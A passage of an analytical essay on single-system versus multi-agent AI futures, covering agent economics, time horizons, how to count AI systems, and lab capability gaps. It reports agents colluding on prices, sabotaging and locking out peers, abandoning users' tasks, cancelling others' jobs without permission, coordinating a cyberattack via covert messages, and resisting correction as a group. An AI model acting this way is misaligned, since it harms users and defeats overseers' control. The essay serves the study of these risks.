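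They also acknowledge other difficulties. Safety checks cost money and take time, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless customers pay extra for certified safety. Agents may learn to stay just below any fixed alarm threshold, so overseers would have to keep some thresholds secret. A completely sealed market would be safe but nearly useless, because agents create value by affecting the outside world.

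### Whether specialists can compete

The cost argument for many systems is weaker when mistakes are expensive to fix. Suppose a general model produces a financial report for $5 and gets it right 95% of the time, while four cheaper agents each do one part for $1 and get that part right 95% of the time. The group costs only $4, but all four parts are right only about 81% of the time. If a bad report costs $2 to fix, the group is cheaper overall, at about $4.40 against $5.10. If it costs $20, the general model is cheaper, at $6 against about $7.70.

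These prices are invented, but the pattern is likely to be common. Cheap specialists would do the work where mistakes matter little, leaving high-stakes work to the most capable general models. The most consequential tasks might then depend on a few models, even if specialists did most of the work.

Shah also doubted that modular systems would keep up on quality. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had overtaken systems built from separately designed parts. He expected services to come first, because structured approaches tend to arrive sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single general agent to outperform the services at most tasks once somebody could build one.

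In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo argued from his own experience. To write the critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how to divide that work between one service that understood ideas and another that wrote essays. He accepted that a powerful AI might have many internal parts, but thought that a system whose parts and connections people had to understand would lose out to one that learned its own parts and connections. If he is right, competition would also weaken whole-system design, which relies on overseers being able to follow what passes between agents.

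Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, try to prove that specialist models can outperform a single general one. A single model has to use one set of parameters for all its tasks. If each task has a different best setting, the shared parameters do worse on every task than a specialist's would. They call this problem the Average Trap.

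They then compare how quickly errors shrink with more training data. Let N be the number of training examples, K the number of tasks, D the number of dimensions in the whole problem, and d the number in the hardest single task. Ignoring constants, the specialists' error divided by the single model's error is K × N^(1/D − 1/d). With ten tasks, D = 20 and d = 5, the specialists' error is about a quarter higher than the single model's at a million examples, but less than half as large at a billion.

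The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the work has already been divided perfectly and that the router, which sends each job to a specialist, almost never picks the wrong one. Ngo objects that much important work cannot be divided this way. The Average Trap also disappears if one network is large enough to have a setting that is best for every task. The proof shows that specialists do better when the work divides cleanly, but it does not resolve the main disagreement.

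### The three-hour limit

Another reason Tomašev and colleagues expected a patchwork was that single agents could not manage long tasks. They wrote that most models' time horizon on software tasks was below three hours. The evaluation organization METR calculates this figure by timing human experts on a set of tasks and finding the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. The three hours therefore refer to how long the tasks take people, and the AI may finish them much faster.

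The leading models' time horizons are now well past three hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. METR had so few very long tasks that the second estimate could plausibly have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

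METR added much longer tasks in November. In the new report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that measuring these abilities is becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, and METR's original chart had the time horizon doubling every four months. At that rate, a horizon of twelve hours in February would reach nearly 70 hours by December. If it doubled every six months, which is closer to the longer-run trend that Cotra describes, it would reach just under 40. Both figures are extrapolations, but even the lower one is about a week of full-time human work.

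The exact time horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them half an hour, so some of the earlier growth in horizons was easier to achieve than it looked. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with task length, so this effect does not explain the progress past three hours.

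This progress affects whether work has to be divided. METR counts something as a long task only if people can't trivially split it up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, but debugging a complex system can be a single task lasting many hours when each repair reveals a new problem. As horizons grow, single agents can do more of the connected work that Ngo thought a collection of services would struggle with.

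Models remain uneven, however. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even among tasks of similar length, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such gaps leave room for complementary agents, but combining the leading models won't help much if they all fail at the same things.

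The patchwork hypothesis is still defensible, but on narrower grounds. In software, it is now hard to argue that single agents can't sustain long work and that general capability must therefore come from a group. The case for the hypothesis rests more on cost and on the judgment-heavy work that no model does well yet.

### Open-ended goals and powerful orchestrators

Some critics think Drexler misjudged what owners of AI want. A collection of services might do everything the productive economy needs, but a person who wants more money would value an agent that earns it without a list of tasks and with hardly any supervision. Armed forces have a similar incentive to use such agents, because they want to stay ahead of their rivals. Owners could choose these agents even if bounded services would be better for everyone else.

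A bounded service can also produce a dangerous plan. Commenting on Shah's summary, Wei Dai imagined asking a planning service for a way to cure cancer and getting a plan that would cause human extinction. A person who read the plan could reject it, but someone in a hurry might connect the planner directly to machines that carry out its plans. Shah replied that the harmful goals would then be in the plan instead of the service. He thought this would make them easier to find and fix, though he couldn't fully explain why.

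Ngo similarly expected companies to remove people to become more efficient. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's implementation of it, the company has no reason to keep one. The narrow AIs could then merge into one system with a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

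The orchestrator is a particular weak point. It needs a broad understanding of the world to combine specialists for unfamiliar tasks, and it may need to follow a plan for a long time. Ngo argued that if it also has goals of its own, it can use all the specialists to pursue them. In the financial report, Agent A decides what the others look for and what the client reads, so corrupting A alone would corrupt the report.

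*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* proposes giving planning, execution and judging to separate agents, so that none can approve its own work. The foundation behind the proposal has its own digital token to promote, but the principle is sensible and familiar from government. Tomašev and colleagues would instead limit how much computing power and influence any agent, orchestrator or group can accumulate. They recognize that somebody has to run the central machinery that enforces these limits, and that powerful people, or the patchwork itself, could take control of it.

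If an orchestrator becomes the real decision-maker, much of the case for single-agent control applies again, because safety would depend on the orchestrator's aims even if thousands of separate agents did the work.

### Whether institutions can keep pace

Firms usually take years to absorb a new technology. With electricity and computing, they had to spend heavily on reorganizing before they became much more productive. A similar delay with AI agents would give regulators, insurers and courts time to adapt. But the common protocols that make a patchwork possible could also make it almost free to add another agent. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this could lead to "hyper-adoption", in which the network grows faster than anyone can build protections around it.

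The protections are already well behind, and many of the measures in the four layers still need development. Railway made its repair only after the PocketOS accident, and hyper-adoption would multiply such failures before the repairs came.

Drexler expected superhuman services to arrive before dangerous general agents, which would let people use the services to build strong defences before facing any opposition. Dai questioned whether there would be such a delay, since someone could combine the services into a general agent, or use them to design one, as soon as they were good enough. Shah agreed that this was a crux and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

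A person can also accept that services will come first and still prefer to work on single agents. Ngo thought that people would eventually build open-ended agents, that these would overtake the services, and that they were much more likely to cause a catastrophe. He argued that cutting a 50% risk by a tenth prevents more harm than cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths, because it removes 5 percentage points of risk rather than 4.5. He was less confident of this conclusion than of his others, and the numbers are only illustrative. If work on agents could cut the larger risk by only 8%, it would remove 4 percentage points, and the smaller risk would be the better target.

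## Deciding what counts as one system

The two forecasts disagree about whether one system or many will matter, so comparing them requires a way to count systems. People are easy to count because each has one body. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a Claude agent in 2030 that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up somebody's home internet. The copies consult another company's model and send out a group of small, cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because something in the chain has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, and it is unclear which AI was responsible, or whether the Claudes were one agent or eighteen.

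*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) raises the same difficulty about systems that people can clone, split into diverging versions or move between machines. As one alternative to counting individuals, it considers adding up computation. That total would measure how much thinking AI does, but not whether the AIs are on the same side.

### One model, a thousand rival firms

Suppose a developer trains one model and rents a million running copies of it to a thousand competing firms based in 30 countries. Each firm gets a thousand copies and organizes them into teams of ten. The figures are hypothetical, but leading laboratories already rent out their models in roughly this way.

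| Level | Count | What the count helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the trained parameters) | 1 | How far a flaw from training would reach |
| Running copies | 1,000,000 | How much work the AIs can do at once |
| Agent teams | 100,000 | What agents can do together that none can do alone |
| Firms | 1,000 customers and one developer | Who gives the instructions and who pays for harm |
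| Countries | 30, or one if the developer's government can cut off the rest | How governments would bargain or fight |

A world in which a thousand firms run copies of one model fits both the single-system forecast, because the copies share one set of weights, and the distributed forecast, because many firms run them. To find out whether they disagree, people who hold the two forecasts would have to say how they expect the copies to behave in a crisis.

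### Three tests that give different answers

One way to count systems is by who can switch the copies off. If they all run on servers that the developer controls, the developer can stop all million, while each firm can stop only its own thousand. If the developer instead publishes the weights and each firm runs the model on its own machines, nobody can stop them all, and the count rises from one to a thousand without any change in the model. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) also sorts agents by who governs them, with a separate chapter on agents "under singular governance".

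An off switch for each agent may not be enough to shut down the group. Anderson's August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites research showing that agents that accept correction individually can still resist it as a group.

Another test is whether the copies share goals. Arbel and colleagues favour this test for legal reasons. They use "thin" identity to mean linking an AI's action to the person behind it, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity means sorting AIs into lasting units that each have coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the AI whose behaviour it is supposed to change.

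An AI's goals come partly from its training and partly from its instructions and accumulated memories. The million copies share the same training, but each firm tells its copies to win business from the other firms, so the copies pursue a thousand different goals in their daily work. But if training left the model with an aim that its developer never intended, every copy probably has it.

Arbel and colleagues propose to draw the boundaries with a new kind of company, the A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. The company would hold the money and computing power its AIs need, so the AIs in charge would have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps whose AIs chose badly would run out of resources and close, and each survivor would come to behave like one agent. The idea is ingenious, but it requires AIs to recognize which other AIs have the same goals.

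The remaining test is whether the copies could come into serious conflict. This test comes closest to the reason people distinguish unipolar from multipolar outcomes, since wars, failed bargains and checks on power all require parties that can oppose each other. It also works for groups within groups, such as the United States, which has some 330 million people with different values but acts as one country in a nuclear standoff.

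The tests often disagree:

| Case | Who can switch them off? | Do they share goals? | Could they seriously conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million rented copies on the developer's servers | One system | A thousand by instruction, perhaps one by training | Up to a thousand |
| The same copies on the firms' own machines | A thousand | A thousand by instruction, perhaps one by training | Up to a thousand |
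| One firm's agents with clashing tasks | One | Several | Several |
| Two developers' models that collude | Two | One, for the purpose at hand | One, while the deal lasts |

Which test to use depends on the safety proposal. If the plan is to build an emergency shutdown into the developer's servers, the million copies count as one system. A plan that relies on the firms' AIs to catch each other's misconduct works only if they are many systems that will oppose each other when one misbehaves. Researchers can test whether copies of one model would do that.

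### Copies that act together

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports experiments on groups of Claude agents. The experiment most like the thousand rival firms was a pricing game. Between three and eight agents sold goods they had bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. Competing sellers should undercut each other until hardly any profit is left. When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. With every direct channel removed, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

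These were separate systems by the goals test, since each was pursuing its own profit, but a customer would have faced something close to a single seller. Sellers of any kind gain from keeping prices up, so the shared model may explain only part of the collusion.

Copies can also fail together when none of them benefits. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Each agent hit on the same bad tactic, so they caused the jam without needing to conspire. In a game-building project, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their separate versions of the code the same name.

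Agreement can also build up as agents watch each other. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues in which agents chose between two meaningless options. One at a time, each agent then saw everyone else's choices and chose again. Nobody told the agents to agree, and they had no memory of earlier rounds, but most models still drifted towards the majority. GPT-4o agents could reach consensus in groups of up to roughly 80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did so in a group of 1,000, the largest in the study. Because these are old models and the choice had no consequences, the result is evidence that agents conform but doesn't show that they can organize. De Marzo worries that a population of individually well-behaved agents could settle into collective misbehaviour just by conforming.

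Copies of one model don't always do the same thing, though. Anthropic gave 45 agents a virtual machine each, a shared forum and identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which flaws were new and valid. For comparison, other agents searched separately, each in a part of the code Anthropic assigned to it. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the separate ones found 21.

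That comparison makes the coordinating group look better than it was. The group used 27 million tokens (the units of text that models process), while the separate agents used 6.5 million, and about half its flaws were outside the core code, where the separate agents had to look. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. For counting systems, the overlap matters more. Both searches found only 12 of the same flaws, and the coordinating agents missed nine that separate copies of the same model had found. With Claude Opus 4.8, the totals were 41 and 14, with three in common, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a LessWrong post about the experiments. Agents with identical weights could still get quite different results because the coordinating agents chose where to look, built their own tools and specialized.

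### Copies that fight

Anthropic also gave copies of one model tasks that could not all be completed. Three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, on a machine that all of them could reach. The agents started with no information about one another. Anthropic did 120 runs with each model and allowed four hours for each run.

Whichever model they ran on, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, disguised their own and in many runs locked the others out. Anthropic could have switched off all three at any moment, which makes them one system if the test is who can shut them down, but they were plainly three by the conflict test.

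How the runs ended varied by model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce, meaning all three agreed to a resolution, in 98% of their 120 runs. Sonnet 5 ranked second, according to the LessWrong post. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, but more capable agents were not simply more peaceful, because Mythos agents often locked the others out before negotiating.

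The owners may not have wanted a truce, either. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to see which programming language made the program perform best. The agent working in Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losers then conceded and abandoned the task their users had given them. A firm would have good reason to complain if its rented agents gave way to a competitor's like this.

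Copies with rival aims colluded in the pricing game but attacked each other over the program, so shared weights alone do not determine whether copies will cooperate or fight. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, since every seller could profit from high prices but only one language could win. To predict what the million rented copies would do, a forecaster would need to know what the firms had told them to do and whether they could all gain by cooperating.

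### Counting brands

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) attributes correlated failure, the risk that systems with something in common all go wrong together, partly to the cost of training. Few organizations can afford to train a leading model, so a great many agents inherit the weaknesses, security holes and biases of a few models. Rival developers also train on much of the same text. It is therefore a mistake to treat models from three developers as three independent systems.

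*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models give the same answer when both are wrong, using 349 models in its largest comparison. It found substantial agreement, especially between models with the same developer or underlying architecture. Two related Llama models from Meta gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, which weakens any plan to have the best models check each other. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because two good models that both answer correctly will be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong.

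*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from three rival firms. It gave GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell in perfect step. These figures probably exaggerate how much the models share, because the measure subtracts the outcome from each forecast. When something happens that everyone reasonably thought unlikely, all forecasters err in the same direction, even if they have nothing in common. Still, other work also finds that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites that work and recommends measuring how models behave instead of counting providers or model families.

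Even models with different flaws can fail together if they rely on the same information. Some systems require a quorum of agents to agree before an action goes ahead, but *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that different models can all approve the same mistake if they use the same corrupted search index or faulty tool.

Mixing model families within a team may not help much. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams of coding agents produced security flaws that recurred across model families, and in a hiring task a bias persisted after the researchers removed the biased agent. Teams that combined different models had the same problems. The experiments covered only teams with an orchestrator, so they don't show how looser networks would behave.

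Failures can also spread between agents. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently found a way to leave each other messages and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson recounts that at least one agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. It is unclear how much the messages changed the agents' behaviour, because an agent was unlikely to find them unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Anderson still concludes that the model monitoring a group of agents should differ from the one it monitors, and ideally come from another family.

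If half of the thousand firms switched to a competitor's model, the number of separate sets of weights would go from one to two. The firms would gain some protection, but less than one might expect from doubling the number of models, especially if they all kept the same cloud host and data suppliers.

### Treating a team as one mind

People also make the reverse mistake and treat a team of agents as a single mind because it has a single owner. Anthropic compared teams with single agents by giving each of four copies of one model only some of the facts needed for a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents knew showed which option was right. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups of the other models did so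 in 17% to 36%, worse than a coin toss. Human committees have the same problem, because members keep quiet about what only they know or stop pressing it once the others seem to agree.

More trust between agents would help there, but it would hurt in Anthropic's companion experiment. In that experiment, one agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent about the liar, though it could have noticed that the reports conflicted. When the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed at about 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

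An official chain of command doesn't necessarily make a team work together. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Making one agent the chief executive had little effect, and all the games were bad. In the largest groups, agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed nearly a thousand code changes but completed few, often because the changes clashed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided clashes mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and combined most of their changes.

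In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) made a more direct comparison of one agent with many. They used the same models for the same jobs, with either one agent serving every user or a separate agent for each. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their work. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30%. Larger teams did worse partly because a smaller share of their agents ever acted. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that share fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

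Some GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall. That would be little comfort to a user whose job was cancelled, who would have no doubt that the agents were separate.

Separate agents did worse than a single one in all four of the study's settings, but better instructions could reverse the result. In a simulated clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook anyone they displaced. Paliskara and colleagues told the separate Opus 5 agents to book urgent patients the same day, finish before ending the call and act on information from relatives. Their success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. In the budget-sharing setting, adding a team leader that ranked jobs by value let small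 teams outperform the single agent. Neither change altered the model's weights, so a group can start or stop working as a unit without anyone training a new model. If the thousand rival firms let one coordinating agent divide up the computing power they share, a regulator who had counted a thousand separate systems might, within months, be dealing with something much closer to one.

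## Measuring how widely capability is spread

Analysts can measure how far apart the best AI systems are today. Test scores alone don't help much, because nobody knows what a lead of 31 points lets its holder do. Analysts therefore convert the gap into time by working out how much earlier the leader first reached the follower's score.

### How to measure a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight models and closed ones (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model that day was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, which scored 337. The first closed model to score at least that much, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had come out 93 days earlier, so the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

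Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so catching up took only 64 of the 93 days. The other 29 days are the time since then, and that number will grow until somebody publishes better weights. So 64 days is the better estimate of how quickly a follower can catch up with a leader, and 93 days is the age of the best freely available capability in early December.

Neither figure shows how long open-weight developers will need to get from 337 to 368. If Fable 5.2 was an unusually large step, it could take them much longer than 64 days.

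The scores come from the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis built to compare models over several years. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate based on item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability. This makes it possible to compare two models that took different tests, as long as enough other models took both. The scale has no natural zero, so a score of 368 doesn't mean a model is 9% better than one that scored 337.

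### The leading laboratory and the runner-up

The forecast that one system will dominate depends most on the gap between the best laboratory and the next best, because a project can hardly override everyone else while a rival has an equally capable system. Among public models, this gap was small in 2026 and sometimes disappeared.

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, another measure from Artificial Analysis (2026). In September, Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first with 53 points and gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 48. In November, it ranked OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra second. Because OpenAI had matched Fable 5.1 in September, its public models were at most about three months behind Anthropic's at the start of December. The actual gap was probably smaller because of GPT-6.2.

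The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. If we apply the look-back method to ECI scores from June 2026, Anthropic's four flagship releases between February and June came 0, 42, 35 and 47 days after OpenAI reached the same level. The 47-day gap is between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3 in April, and Anthropic's Fable 5, which scored 161.0 in June. Epoch's error range for each score is about 158 to 170, so it isn't clear which model was better.

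GPT-4 led this index for 352 days from March 2023. None of the 17 later leaders held the lead for 100 days, and the median was about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* attributes the contrast partly to GPT-4 having been far ahead of its time and partly to much fiercer competition since. Epoch also counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader, and some leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

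The seven-week figure is for individual models. A laboratory can hold the lead for longer by releasing a model that beats its own previous one, as OpenAI did when o1 replaced o1-mini. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, the lead passed from one laboratory to another 12 times between March 2023 and November 2026. GPT-4 led for the first year, so after that each laboratory held the lead for a little under three months at a time, on average.

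Small gaps on these indexes are not very reliable, because Epoch recalculates every score when it adds models and benchmarks. In one version of the index, GPT-5.5 Pro was 2.7 points ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a version published a few weeks later, the gap was 6.2 points. Epoch has found that the frontier rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. At that rate, Google's lag grew from a little over two months to more than five, although neither company had released anything between the two versions.

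Another way to compare laboratories is to have people vote between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reported ratings from such votes in March: 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. The ratings work like those in chess, so a 22-point lead means that Anthropic's model would win about 53% of votes against OpenAI's. It would win about 61% against the model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, which was rated 1,424. However, voters mostly judge answers to ordinary requests, and two models that handle those equally well may differ a lot in their ability to design a new AI.

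### Open weights and national borders

Epoch AI estimated that the gap between closed and open-weight models has averaged four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the ECI, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Raschka's figures vary widely between releases. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175.

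At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points would take about seven months to close, much longer than four months. The two figures differ partly because the leaders' scores rise in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.4 in April 2026. The record for closed models had jumped from 150.5 to 153.4 the previous November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the look-back method dates Kimi's level to that day. A smooth line through the same scores would have passed 151.4 several weeks earlier. Anyone who quotes a lag should therefore say which method they used.

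The gap between the United States and China matters more for the balance between governments. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

These two gaps often involve almost the same models, because the best open-weight models are Chinese, so they aren't independent evidence. On Epoch's June scores, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max, at 153.2, and the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese firm Z.ai, at 152.7. Raschka's 93 days is therefore also an upper limit on China's lag behind the United States on the Progress Index. That is shorter than the four-month minimum on Epoch's index, but the two indexes use different tests, so the comparison doesn't prove that China is closer to the United States than ever before.

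American open-weight models are further behind. The best of them in December, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. An American firm that wants to run a model on its own machines but won't use a Chinese one has to accept a model about three months further behind.

### Gaps in particular skills

A general score can hide large differences between skills, and the case for worrying about one dominant system often depends on a few dangerous skills. Cybersecurity is the best measured of these.

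*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares the model's overall and cyber abilities with those of earlier closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports its results on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a particular flaw, and on a smaller set of simulated attacks on whole networks. Together with Epoch's general index, these reports give five estimates of how far behind GLM-5.2 was when it came out in June 2026.

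| Measure | Closed model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About six months |
| Epoch AI, general index | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | About seven months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About four months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About four months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under seven months |

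GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber skills than it was overall, but only on tasks that didn't require a long attack. In one simulation, an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI also has fewer of these simulations than narrow tasks, so it treats them as weaker evidence.

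AISI's overall estimate is four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months it estimated for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* listed a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, so the gap may have stopped shrinking. However, the two organizations use different tests, and their ranges overlap.

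An average score can also hide a skill that the follower lacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open-weight model's 24%. But it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a 32-step network attack, it finished one attempt in ten, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results from them.

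Developers can also widen a gap on purpose. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. The lower score understates what Moonshot could have built, and somebody with the weights and suitable data might be able to train some of the skill back in. A gap in a dangerous skill can therefore close in much less time than the follower originally took to learn it.

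### Chips and money

Scores mostly measure what one copy of a model can do. The owner's supply of chips determines how many copies the owner can run at once and how large a model they can train next. Chips are spread much less evenly than scores.

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) compared one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, with the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch estimated that Huawei's site had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That figure is for two sites and doesn't measure the gap between the two countries' total computing power. The rest of the world has less computing power than either country. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run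 frontier systems.

A laboratory with far fewer chips can stay within months of the leader on test scores, because reaching a given level takes less computation the second time. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek trained its V4 Pro model with about a seventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and the two models have almost the same ECI score, though DeepSeek released its model eight and a half months later. Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the ratio could be well off, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of seven for the two models to have taken the same amount of computation.

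Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro. But more attempts help only if the model has some chance of succeeding. V4 Pro did worse in AISI's network simulations than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model of its time.

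Very few firms can afford to stay at the front. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. If that continued for three years, a firm would need 8 to 43 times its present budget to keep its place.

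How widely capability appears to be spread therefore depends on which quantity a forecast uses. By benchmark scores, several laboratories in two countries are within months of each other, as the distributed forecast would suggest. If power comes from running millions of copies at once, far fewer organizations can compete, and publishing a model's weights doesn't add many more, because most people who download them can afford to run only a few copies.

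### Models that nobody outside can use

All the lags so far depend on when models became public, but laboratories use their best models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached his scores earlier with private models.

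The error this causes depends on how long each side waits:

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

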